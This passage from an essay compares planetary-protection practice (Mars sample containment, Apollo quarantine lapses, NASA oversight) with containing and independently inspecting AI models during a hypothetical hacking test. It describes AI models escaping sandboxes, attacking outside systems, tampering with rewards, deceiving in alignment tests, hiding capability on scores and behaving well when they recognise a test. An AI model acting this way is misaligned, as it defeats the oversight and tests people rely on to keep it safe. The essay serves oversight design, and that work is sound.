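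If the results leave an important decision open, the company could ask the owners of a few real servers for permission to test the model against them, and let it reach only those servers. This test would be more realistic than one on an imitation internet, and the intended targets would belong to people who had agreed to the risk. The connection to those servers would still be a real gap in the containment, so the evaluator would need to rehearse it separately before the new model used it.

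## Containing returned samples and deciding on release

After the last run of the hacking test, the company still has to get the results out of the sandbox. Planetary scientists have a similar problem with rock from Mars. They have to bring it to Earth before they know whether it is safe, because they need laboratories here to find out.

### From Mars to a sealed laboratory

The first step in a restricted Earth return is to "break the chain of contact" with Mars. Martian dust can cling to the outside of a sample container, so sealing the rock inside is not enough. COSPAR requires the mission to sterilize anything that unsterilized Martian particles have touched, or seal it inside something clean, before it reaches Earth or the Moon.

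In Stanford University's *'Planetary quarantine' report reviews risks of alien contamination of Earth* (2020), Scott Hubbard, NASA's first Mars programme director, described a plan for machines to seal and weld the containers for NASA and ESA's Mars samples automatically, creating three or four layers of containment. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* (2026) reports that microbes on dust particles and a spacecraft's outer surfaces can become inactive within a few Martian days in orbit. Microbes inside a sealed tube would have much more protection.

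The containers must stay closed all the way back to Earth, and COSPAR prohibits any destructive impact on return. The samples then go to a receiving laboratory. Hubbard thinks they are extremely unlikely to contain anything that could infect Earth, but says scientists will treat them like the Ebola virus until somebody proves them safe. In *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (2025), Whetsel, Levine and colleagues call this principle "assured containment" and say it remains central to both agencies' planning.

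Space in such a laboratory is scarce. Carrier and colleagues, who advised on its design, want it to do only work that outside laboratories could not reasonably do. That work includes the safety tests, a first description of the samples, and measurements that delay or sterilization would spoil.

COSPAR allows a piece of the sample to leave containment only after a programme of life-detection and hazard tests, or after a proven sterilization process. If the tests find something that can replicate and does not come from Earth, the sample stays contained unless scientists sterilize it. Sterilizing everything at the start would avoid the wait for test results but could destroy the fragile molecules that scientists most want to study.

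### Abandoning a sample in space

COSPAR also decided in advance that a team should abandon a restricted sample in space if the team thinks containment is compromised and cannot sterilize the sample. A team might also have to abandon a sample if new evidence changed its return from unrestricted to restricted.

The rule applies even when a leak is unproven. If a sensor indicates that one seal did not close, the team must give up the sample unless it can confirm that the sample was contained or sterilize the rock, even though the sensor may be faulty and the rock is probably harmless. Without a rule, people who had spent ten years on the mission would have to make that choice in a few days, with strong motives to believe that the sensor was wrong.

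The rule works only while the spacecraft can still turn away, so engineers need to check the seals before the manoeuvre that commits the capsule to landing. No mission has yet had to abandon a sample under this rule, so nobody knows whether an agency would follow it.

### How many pieces to test

In 2022 COSPAR published its Sample Safety Assessment Framework, a method for deciding whether Martian samples can leave containment. Its working group set out to judge whether the samples could harm Earth, but concluded that nobody could predict what an unknown organism would do in a new environment. It therefore narrowed the question to whether scientists can rule out Martian life in the samples. Under the framework, scientists start by assuming that life is present and test whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. If it isn't, the samples stay in containment for a review.

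A team that NASA and ESA assembled in 2023 turned this into a proposed protocol, which McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, describe in three steps:

1. Scientists measure how much the material varies within and between tubes, to work out how many pieces they need to test.
2. They compare the organic molecules in those pieces with what chemistry could produce without life. Life on Earth builds large molecules from a fairly small set of parts, while lifeless chemistry tends to produce a more varied mixture.
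3. If something looks biological, they ask whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from Earth.

Fossils can leave containment because they cannot reproduce. Signs of recent Martian life trigger a "hold and review". The team found no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry was alive and able to reproduce, so it treats any such sign as a possible hazard.

The number of pieces to test depends on how sure people want to be, and COSPAR's working group left that level of assurance for others to set. In an invented example, a tube has a 1 in 100 chance of containing Martian life, and a test detects it in 90 per cent of the pieces that contain traces. Scientists want enough clean results to bring the chance below 1 in 10,000. Each piece weighs a tenth of a gram, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm.

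| Share of pieces with traces, if there is life | Pieces to test | Rock used | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 8 | 0.8 g | 8 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 49 | 4.9 g | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 511 | 51 g | 99 per cent |

Perseverance's rock samples weigh about 10 to 25 grams each, so in the last case the tests would need more rock than any tube holds. A clean result therefore means little until scientists know how evenly life would be spread through the rock. Its meaning also depends on how sensitive the tests are. According to McDonnell and colleagues, one portable DNA sequencer can identify species from as little as 2 picograms of DNA. That is roughly the amount in 400 bacteria, so a piece of rock containing 20 might pass.

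McDonnell and colleagues conclude that no practical test or series of tests could completely rule out extraterrestrial microbes. Their protocol combines the evidence with existing knowledge of Mars and allows samples to be released once the remaining risk falls below an agreed threshold. The statistical model for this was still unpublished when their paper appeared in May 2026, so outsiders could not check how much a test that found no microbes would lower the estimated risk.

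As the last column of the table shows, each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, which could keep a harmless sample in containment. Martian samples are especially prone to false positives because they probably contain less than 40 parts per million of organic carbon, so a trace of lubricant or a few skin cells could stand out. The team wants scientists to compare any suspicious finding with a record of the microbes and chemicals that were on the spacecraft before launch. It also avoids methods that copy DNA many times before reading it, because they can multiply contamination from Earth and would detect Martian life only if it used the same kind of DNA as life on Earth.

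### What happened with Apollo

Most practical experience of quarantine comes from the first Moon landings. In 1964 a conference of American scientists and officials could not rule out life on the Moon. It recommended at least three weeks of strict quarantine for the astronauts and "absolute biological barriers" around the samples, according to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002).

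The historian Dagomar Degroot studied NASA's records and reported in the journal *Isis* in 2023 that the scientists at the conference considered quarantine necessary but expected it to fail. At best, according to the Deccan Herald, it would slow the microbes down until somebody found a countermeasure. NASA, however, told the public that it could protect the planet.

The biggest gap in containment came when the capsule was recovered from the Pacific Ocean. NASA had planned to lift it onto an aircraft carrier with the astronauts inside and open it only after connecting it to a containment unit. In October 1966, planners found that no carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out while the capsule was still in the water. An interagency committee approved the change because filters would clean the cabin air on the way home, but it discounted the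 dust that the astronauts would bring in on their suits and equipment.

The committee raised the issue of dust again in April 1968. By then NASA was committed to its plan, and its only response was to have the astronauts vacuum the cabin. The committee also objected that the capsule would vent air into the atmosphere at about 3,000 metres, but NASA decided that a 14-kilogram filter would be too heavy. The venting protected the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, according to the Space.com article *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*. The capsule vented and opened as planned in 1969, although a NASA official had written in 1965 that the agency was morally obliged to prevent contamination even if that changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule.

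The receiving laboratory in Houston was also unready. Outside experts who inspected it in February 1969 found faulty equipment and staff who were not fully trained. In June NASA held a final rehearsal and temporarily put a senior manager in charge. The technical staff thought the rehearsal had gone as badly as one in March, but the manager declared it a success and certified the laboratory the month before Apollo 11 landed.

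Degroot found inspection reports of sealed glove boxes and sterilizing ovens that had cracked, leaked or flooded. After the mission, 24 workers went into quarantine because of exposure to lunar material. The Deccan Herald attributes the exposure to laboratory failures, but the Space.com article says it happened while the workers were helping the astronauts out of the capsule. Time's *Space: Terrestrial Troubles* (1969) supports the first account for at least some of them, describing a leak that exposed four technicians to lunar dust. It also reports ten contamination alarms in nearly three weeks, most of them false.

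The tests could not have shown that the Moon was lifeless. NASA planned to test 1.2 kilograms of material, about 5 per cent of the expected collection, on cultures, plants, eggs and animals. To simplify the work, its advisers had decided to look only for infectious organisms. The tests might have missed a microbe that could spread through the sea but did no harm to the species in the laboratory.

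Degroot believes that the most likely kinds of lunar microbe would have infected the astronauts, escaped into the Pacific and got out of the laboratory. "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed," he writes, in a passage quoted by IFLScience. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the National Research Council had documented the open hatch and the venting two decades earlier. Those two gaps alone meant that even a perfect laboratory would have made little difference.

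### The next samples

Planning for Mars is more careful, but NASA no longer has a mission to fetch the rock samples that Perseverance has already sealed in tubes. Its Mars Sample Return campaign was cancelled in January 2026. China plans to bring Martian material back in 2031 with its Tianwen-3 mission, so a Chinese laboratory may be the first to face these decisions. COSPAR's rules for restricted return cover that mission too, but they are not legally binding.

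In October 2026, Y. L. Li proposed that NASA, ESA and China's space agency fly a joint mission to bring back samples from Mars before astronauts contaminate it (abstract republished in Cowing, 2026, *A Proposal To Make Mars Sample Return A Collaborative NASA, ESA, And CNSA Effort*). Li suggests drilling in a basin where salty water may carry microbes up from deep underground, which would be a better place to look for life than the dry surface of the crater where Perseverance landed. Because samples from the basin would be more likely to contain life, containment would matter more and a negative test result would be less convincing.

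Another proposal would keep the samples away from Earth at first. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* reports that a former Pentagon strategist and a biologist who studies invasive species want NASA to build a containment laboratory on the Moon, where robots would open and study the samples. The news site ECOticias (2026) cites the 2004 crash of NASA's Genesis capsule as a reason for caution about direct returns. The capsule's parachutes failed, and it hit the Utah desert at about 310 kilometres per hour. Genesis carried particles from the Sun, which posed no biological hazard, but a similar crash with Martian rock could break every layer of containment at once.

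A crash on the Moon would not release anything into an ocean or a forest, but COSPAR protects the Moon too, and its abandonment rule keeps doubtful samples away from both the Moon and Earth. NASA plans a base near the Moon's south pole. If its astronauts shared equipment with the laboratory, or went home soon after a leak, the Moon's distance from Earth would give little protection. The proposal would need a separate quarantine for people and equipment leaving the Moon, which would restrict some of the free travel COSPAR wants to protect.

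### What leaves an AI test

No source applies these steps to AI, so the rest of this comparison is an inference. The hacking test will produce several kinds of material, and a single decision to release "the results" would apply equally to a number and a working attack.

| What leaves | How it could do harm | What would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The total score | Hardly at all | A program outside the sandbox calculates it and passes on only the number |
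| Written answers and records of runs | They may describe working attacks, or contain instructions that influence another AI model | Reviewers read them on a computer with no internet access and pass on only the extracts that others need |
| Code and files | They may do more than they appear to when somebody runs them | Engineers rewrite what they need from a description, and delete the rest |
| Passwords and access keys | They may still open real systems | Nothing; the owners cancel them |
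| The model | It may help attackers, or act outside its instructions | Tests and safeguards suited to the form of release |

Releasing only the score is the closest equivalent to sterilization. A total between 0 and 10,000 carries about as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers, which leaves almost no room for anything harmful. But the score also omits most of what the researchers want to know, much as sterilized rock does. They will need the records to find out how the model solved its tasks and whether it cheated.

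Those records need more care than ordinary text, especially if the company uses another model to read them. OpenAI's agents changed one another's behaviour by leaving messages, and a message in a record could affect the model reading it in the same way. That model should have no tools or internet access, so that the worst it can do is write a misleading summary. People can check a sample of its summaries against the originals.

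Code is harder to clear than text because a reviewer may miss what it does. Fifteen real systems ran the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published. Running suspicious code in a second sandbox would catch some problems, but code can run harmlessly during inspection and still cause damage later. Deleting a program takes less work than proving it safe, so deletion makes sense unless the company has a strong reason to keep it. Passwords are the easiest case, since cancelling one makes every copy useless, including copies nobody knows about.

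The model is the hardest to clear for release. Its ability to find security flaws is a hazard but also one reason customers want it, so the company cannot clear the model by showing that the hazard is absent. The company has to show that the safeguards are strong enough for a particular kind of release. A model might be cleared to run on the company's own servers but not for release as published weights, because users with the weights could remove the safeguards.

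### When OpenAI refused a release

A company can stop a release it has already scheduled. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had found more deception, and that the model had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

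OpenAI's decision is better evidence of restraint than a written policy, because the company gave up something it wanted. It is weaker evidence that a rule binds the company, because OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and its leaders could have decided differently. Like Anthropic's later pause, the decision did not by itself restrict internal use of the model.

The delay was short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A space agency that abandons a Martian sample may wait a decade for another, so an AI developer should find it easier to accept a rule that sometimes makes it give up a model.

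### What a clean result proves about a model

COSPAR's framework starts by assuming that a returned sample contains life. AI testers could likewise start by assuming that a model is dangerous, then calculate how well their results rule this out. The calculation is much like the one for Martian rock, unless the model can recognize that it is being tested.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would attack outsiders' computers during ordinary work. A model of that kind would do so in 1 of every 100 simulated runs, and the testers see 1,000 clean runs. If the model cannot tell the simulation from real work, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 in 200,000. But suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a dangerous model would recognize every simulation and behave well. The result is then very different:

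(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent

Another million clean runs would barely change this figure. To lower it, the testers have to make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. Cutting the chance of recognition from 1 in 5 to 1 in 20 would reduce the remaining risk to about 0.6 per cent. The testers could do this by building tests from real work, or by looking for signs of recognition inside the model instead of relying on what it writes.

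A test with many false positives will delay the release of useful, harmless models, and staff may start to dismiss its warnings. The company should keep a flagged model in containment while it investigates, without announcing that the model is dangerous. It can easily repeat an AI test, whereas a scientist who has ground up a piece of Martian rock cannot test that piece again.

### Can a developer bind itself?

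An abandonment rule is useful only if it holds when somebody wants to break it. NASA broke its 1965 promise because a filter was too heavy and a crane was too weak. The promise was a statement of principle in a memo, and by the time the committee objected, changing the spacecraft would have delayed the mission. Anthropic likewise rewrote its safety policy in 2026 when it decided that keeping its earlier commitments unilaterally would be unwise.

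AI developers may also be tempted to return to a model they have abandoned, because it remains on a disk and its value is obvious to everyone in the company. Space agencies don't face this temptation with a sample, because the decision to abandon it is hard to reverse once the spacecraft has flown past Earth. Deleting the model's weights would remove the temptation, but it would also destroy evidence. Anthropic changed its explanation of the Mythos 5 incident after running the model again, which it could not have done if it had deleted the model.

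A better arrangement is to encrypt the weights and split the key with an outside organization, so that neither side can use the model alone. The company could still train a similar model from the same data, but that would take time and money, and the new model would have to go through the tests too.

The rule also needs to avoid punishing people for reporting problems. If any doubt about a sandbox meant the permanent loss of a valuable model, staff would have a reason not to look very hard. The company can reduce this pressure by abandoning files readily and models only when it cannot explain what happened. For the hypothetical hacking test, the company and its evaluator could sign these terms before the first run:

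1. If a monitor or a member of staff finds evidence that anything may have left the sandboxes outside the agreed route, every run stops. Nobody has to prove that it did leave.
2. The evaluator cancels all passwords and keys from the test. It deletes all code and files that it cannot account for, except one encrypted copy for investigators.
3. The company does not release the model, or use it for other work, while the investigation continues.
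4. The company has 60 days to explain how the material got out, account for where it went, and show in a new test that the cause is gone. If it cannot do all three, it abandons the model and encrypts the weights under a shared key.
5. A competitor's release, a missed launch date or a good score on another test does not extend the deadline.

The 60-day deadline is a guess, and a company might reasonably choose 30 or 90 days. It matters more that the company fixes the deadline before anyone knows how good the model is. If the model captures 90 per cent of the flags, the people who would profit from it will think any deadline is too short.

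These terms would do little about a model that had already copied its weights to a stranger's computer. The company would then have to warn the owners of the affected machines and ask for their help in finding the copies, whether or not it had abandoned its own copy. COSPAR's rule has the same limit, because it can keep a spacecraft from landing but does not help once the capsule has broken open on the ground.

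## Who certifies that the rules were followed

The terms for the hacking test are useful only if someone notices when the company or its evaluator breaks them. Space agencies have a similar problem, because a contaminated lander looks much like a clean one and nobody can swab it after launch. They rely on people who did not build the lander to check it beforehand.

### NASA's planetary protection officer

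The team that builds a NASA spacecraft does most of the checking. It counts the spores, keeps the records and reports that it has met the requirements. The agency's Planetary Protection Officer, currently Nick Benardini, then reviews the team's work.

Under NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), the planetary protection officer arranges separate spore counts on the spacecraft and in its cleanrooms, observes important tests and looks for trends in the team's data. The project manager must provide access to the hardware, facilities and documents, and must report any anomaly. NASA's definition of an anomaly includes a result that nobody understands, even if it is within limits. The officer decides which anomalies to investigate, so the team cannot dismiss one on its own.

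A project also needs outside agreement at each stage. The directorate that runs the mission assigns its category, but the officer has to agree. For missions with a greater biological risk, the agency's chief of safety makes the decision, acting on the officer's recommendation, according to *NASA's Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation* (Seasly, 2022). For ESCAPADE, a recent mission to Mars, NASA (2026) told COSPAR that it had completed the independent verification and the reports due before and after launch.

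A separate count can reveal that a technician swabbed carelessly or that a team sampled only the cleanest surfaces. It is less likely to reveal a weakness in the method. If the officer's staff use the standard spore test, they will miss the same organisms the team missed.

### Who the officer answers to

Until 2017, the officer worked in the Science Mission Directorate, which runs NASA's planetary missions. Under NASA's *NPD 8020.7G*, the officer acted on behalf of the directorate's head. Requests for exceptions also went through the head before reaching the agency's Administrator, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. An officer who wanted to delay a launch therefore had to persuade a boss who was responsible for that launch.

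NASA moved its planetary protection office to its safety organization in 2017. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) found the transition incomplete. The office still wrote policy, carried it out and checked compliance, and the reviewers thought these duties conflicted. They also wanted NASA to restore an independent advisory body, because its earlier committee no longer operated. Benardini, Lalime and Spry briefed a National Academies committee on planetary protection in March 2026 (*Office of Planetary Protection Update*), but such committees advise and do not inspect spacecraft.

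The move made the officer more independent of the project, but not of NASA. The directorate that runs a mission still has to provide the resources for overseeing it. The Administrator is in charge of both the people who fly missions and the people who check them, and can change the rules used in those checks, as Isaacman did in September.

Somebody has to be able to update old rules, and an official who answers to an elected government is a reasonable choice. The danger is that an agency will change a rule because one of its own missions cannot meet it. An officer inside the agency can object but has little power to prevent the change.

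COSPAR provides an outside standard, although NASA helps to write it. According to the National Academies, the policy's five categories came from NASA's own policy. COSPAR cannot inspect a spacecraft or stop a launch, but European and Japanese missions have followed its guidelines, as did India's Mars orbiter. The most disputed case was the Russian mission Phobos-Grunt, launched in 2011. Some scientists and lawyers said it violated the guidelines and even the Outer Space Treaty, but it never left Earth orbit, so the dispute had no practical consequences.

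NASA can certify that its own lander is clean, but it needs outside approval to bring back samples that might be dangerous, such as Martian rock. Under a 1977 presidential directive, an agency planning an experiment that could do large-scale environmental harm must file a formal statement of the likely effects, and the head of the White House science office has to approve the experiment. The National Academies called the directive out of date, partly because it leaves out some federal agencies that should have a role. It also gives no vote to other countries, even though a dangerous organism could spread to them.

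### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA's Curiosity rover left for Mars on 26 November 2011 with a drill. Engineers had sterilized its drill bits and sealed them in a box, which the rover was supposed to open after landing. About six months before launch, they began to worry that a rough landing could damage the mechanism that loaded the bits. They opened the box and fitted one bit to the drill, so that the rover could drill at least some rock even if the mechanism failed. The Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012) reports that they worked in a near-sterile environment.

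NASA's procedures required the engineers to consult Catharine Conley, the Planetary Protection Officer, but they opened the box before asking her. Two press accounts agree on this but differ on when she found out. In Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, published soon after launch, she said that the request to deviate from the plan had arrived only "several months ago". The Los Angeles Times reported that she learned of it shortly before launch, too late for a remedy.

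On 1 November, less than four weeks before launch, Conley had the mission reclassified. The original category would have let the rover explore a region with ice or water, but the new one allowed it to touch the surface only where there was neither. If Curiosity found ice, it would have to study the ice from a distance with instruments such as its laser.

NASA officials defended the decision as a calculated risk. Ice near the surface was unlikely at the landing site, and without a bit in place the rover might never have drilled. Conley agreed that the site required only a clean rover, not a sterile one, and told WKNO FM (2012) that Curiosity had not violated any requirements.

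The engineers may well have made the right choice, but they made it without involving the person responsible for the contamination risk. The final record also makes the process look better than it was, because the mission complied with its rules once the category had changed, and anyone who counted violations would have found none. The reclassification took away the rover's permission to touch ice, but this mattered little because nobody expected to find any. If the engineers had opened the same box on a mission to drill into ice, NASA would have had to choose between the launch date and the rules.

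NASA's 2021 rules address this failure. A project must report planned and actual departures from its requirements, and must be categorized again if the mission's design or similar details change. But the officer still depends on engineers to recognize that a change matters and to report it. A tamper-evident seal on the box, with a photograph sent to the officer every week, would have depended less on their judgement.

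### Animals on a private lander

Beresheet was a small Moon lander built by SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, and the state-owned company Israel Aerospace Industries. It took off from Florida in February 2019 and crashed on the Moon that April. It carried a miniature library from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that stores copies of human knowledge in remote places. In August, Wired reported that the library also held several thousand dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water. The foundation had not told the regulators about them.

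The tardigrades probably did no harm. They cannot become active without water, and COSPAR puts the Moon in Category II, which sets no limit on living organisms but does require records. In this case, the recordkeeping failed. If the foundation had put the same package on a Mars lander, the builders might have certified the spacecraft as clean with thousands of animals inside, because swabbing the outside would not have detected them.

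American law made such an omission easier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses private launches and re-entries, and can review a payload for its effects on safety, national security and the country's international obligations. But the National Academies reported in 2018 that the FAA had no authority over what a private spacecraft did after launch. It was also unclear whether the FAA's power to license re-entries let it review precautions for a private sample return. No other federal agency could authorize and continually supervise such a mission, although the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to do both.

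NASA can fill part of this gap because private missions often want its help. Under its 2021 rules, it may provide equipment, data or communications only if the recipient makes reasonable efforts to follow measures like COSPAR's. A company that needs nothing from NASA can ignore this condition, and NASA cannot judge cargo that nobody has declared. Leslie Tennen, writing for the International Institute of Space Law, describes a wider gap in which states have not applied COSPAR's policy to private missions in their regulations.

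In April 2018, before Beresheet flew, the House of Representatives passed a bill to put most private space activities under the Commerce Department, but the Senate had not acted on it when the National Academies reported. The bill might have weakened planetary protection, since it told the government not to presume that the country's treaty obligations bound private companies. In August 2025 an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorizing new kinds of missions case by case. The gap that the National Academies had described was therefore still open seven years later, and a proposal alone would not close it.

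### Inspectors who can close a laboratory

US laboratories that handle the most dangerous known pathogens face a much stricter system. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, studied this system, the Federal Select Agent Program, as a possible model for regulating AI. A laboratory must register before possessing any pathogen or toxin on the programme's list. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the people involved, and federal inspectors visit before granting approval. The laboratory also needs plans for preventing theft, protecting its staff and responding to accidents. It must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors often arrive unannounced in between.

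By 2016 the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten organizations, at a time when around 300 were registered. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments. These figures show that inspectors find and act on problems, but not how many they miss. Some of the evidence for the programme's success comes from interviews with three of its former officials, who may be biased in its favour.

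The programme regulates research as well as the use of its results, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory that has no plan to release it. An unreleased AI model can likewise escape during a hacking test. The programme's main weakness is that its list covers pathogens already known to be dangerous and leaves out new ones that somebody might engineer. An untested AI model is also missing from any list of known hazards.

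Canada handles this better. It keeps a list but also requires a licence for potentially dangerous work on new pathogens, and applicants must assess the risks and plan how to control them. A similar rule for AI could require developers to register any test that lets an unreleased model run programs with its safeguards off, even if no one has shown the model to be dangerous.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

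AI developers have begun to voluntarily admit outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to that of employees. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights.

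A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's officer | The spacecraft, facilities and documents | Withhold agreement, or advise the safety chief to do so |
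| Select Agent inspectors | Registered laboratories, often without warning | Suspend or revoke a registration |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Publish, subject to narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Publish, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

The AI evaluators can publish more freely than an officer inside NASA, but they do not appear to have the officer's power to hold up the work. Comparing them to bank examiners therefore makes Anthropic's oversight look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave and their regulator can give the bank orders.

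Even limited access can produce unwelcome findings. In its October review, METR considered Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented one. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

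Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could help an attacker. But without METR's review, readers of the public version would not have known that the missing examples pointed to weaker monitoring. An evaluator should at least be able to state publicly that a redaction changed its conclusion, and in which direction.

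Some members of Congress want to replace these voluntary arrangements with legally binding ones. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main feature | Relevance to a test before release |
|---|---|---|
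| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator would have no federal standard for sandboxes to enforce |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval might come only after the riskiest tests |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could be present during the tests |

The last column is an inference from how the proposals work. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Select Agent Program because its evaluators would be on site while the company was still testing. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the government would have to hire people who can understand what they see. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that federal biology inspectors mostly have adequate expertise, but warned that governments have struggled to recruit AI specialists.

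### Independent checkers can be wrong

Irregular was independent of Anthropic, but it hosted the faulty environments in which Claude reached real systems. Its independence may have made the fault harder to find, because each company could assume that the other had checked the connection. Under NASA's rules, a manager may delegate a task but remains accountable for the outcome. By that standard, a developer that sends its model to an outside evaluator is still responsible for which systems the model reaches.

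METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which lets it compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect both. Irregular poses the same risk to its clients. OpenAI's use of four organizations gives some protection, provided that more than one of them examines each problem.

The company in the hypothetical test could measure a prospective inspector's competence by planting faults in some test sandboxes, such as an open internet connection or a shared service that passes messages, and checking which ones the inspector finds. Finding all of ten planted faults would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the inspector misses fewer than about 26 per cent of such faults. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent would take about 60 faults, with none missed.

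An internal check can also fail, as Anthropic's did in the spring of 2026. Its models learn partly in training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward success. By then, the company was producing these environments faster than its reviewers could vet them, and some let a model earn the reward by cheating. A fraction of training runs had also used the model's private reasoning by accident, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide its thinking.

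In April the company stopped all changes to these training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from opportunities to cheat to tasks that did not work. Its staff had to certify each repaired environment again, and any that failed could not go back into training.

Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment concentrated the flawed environments far more than ordinary training would, so it shows that they can cause this behavior but doesn't measure how much they contributed to the summer's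 incidents.

Even the improved process let some flawed environments through, because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and the monitor flags 90 of these along with 60 sound ones. The reviewers correctly clear the 60 sound ones but also clear 18 of the 90 flawed ones.

| | Flawed environments that stay in use |
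|---|---|
| Monitor alone, with every flag upheld | 10 |
| One reviewer can dismiss a flag | 28 |
| Two reviewers must agree, and err independently | About 14 |

Human review spares 60 sound environments from needless repair, but nearly triples the number of flawed ones that remain. A second reviewer removes most of the extra errors, but would help less if both reviewers had learned to distrust the monitor, or if both worked for a manager who needed the environments back quickly. Anthropic has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

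### Who should be able to stop the test

Commercial pressure can influence people who are acting in good faith. Curiosity's engineers wanted a working drill, and reviewers at an AI company may sincerely believe that the tenth warning of the day is a false alarm like the previous nine. The people deciding on a delay can easily see how it would hurt them, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers who will never hear of it. Outside evaluators feel some of the same pressure, because a developer can choose a more agreeable evaluator next time.

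Planetary protection suggests giving an outside body a veto when people outside the organisation would bear the harm. NASA certifies its own precautions against forward contamination but needs White House approval to bring restricted samples back to Earth. The same division would be too lenient for AI, because contamination on Mars mainly damages scientific evidence, while a spoiled AI test can endanger the public. If the model in the hacking test scores 40 per cent because it held back, the company may release it with safeguards that are too weak. An outsider should therefore be able to challenge the score as well as the containment.

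For the hypothetical test, the company and the evaluator could hire an inspector that built neither the model nor the sandboxes. The inspector's powers described below are a proposal and do not come from any existing agreement.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Start the test | The company, once the inspector has checked the sandboxes and agreed |
| Stop it | The company, the evaluator or the inspector, without having to convince the others |
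| Restart it | The company, once the inspector accepts the explanation for the stop |
| Accept the score | The company, but the inspector may publish a disagreement |
| Redact the inspector's report | The company, for passwords and working attacks only, with each gap marked |
| Relax the terms | Nobody until the test is over |

OpenAI's premature restart in July suggests that the most important power is deciding when runs can restart. An inspector might have missed the agents' messages too, but would have had no product that depended on the result, and could have asked why the package service had failed before agreeing to more runs.

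Freezing the terms would stop a company from rewriting its own rules halfway through a test it was failing. It could still loosen them for its next test after announcing the change, and if the terms prove unworkable, it can stop and begin again under new ones. Software should automatically notify the inspector whenever anyone changes a sandbox's configuration, even if the engineer who makes the change thinks it too small to mention. This would prevent a repeat of Conley's late discovery.

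A veto can also do damage, because an inspector who fears blame more than delay may never agree to a restart. The company could then lose information it needs to protect its customers. The National Academies wanted NASA to have a clear procedure for resolving disagreements over planetary protection. Similarly, the company and the inspector could name a small panel in advance to hear any appeal within a week, while the test stays stopped.

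The company should not be able to dismiss the inspector for an unwelcome decision. It could pay the whole fee before the first run, under a contract it cannot end early, but it would still choose whom to hire for the next test. If several developers paid into a common fund that assigned inspectors to them, an inspector would have less reason to please any one of them. A government inspectorate could also inspect developers who never volunteered.
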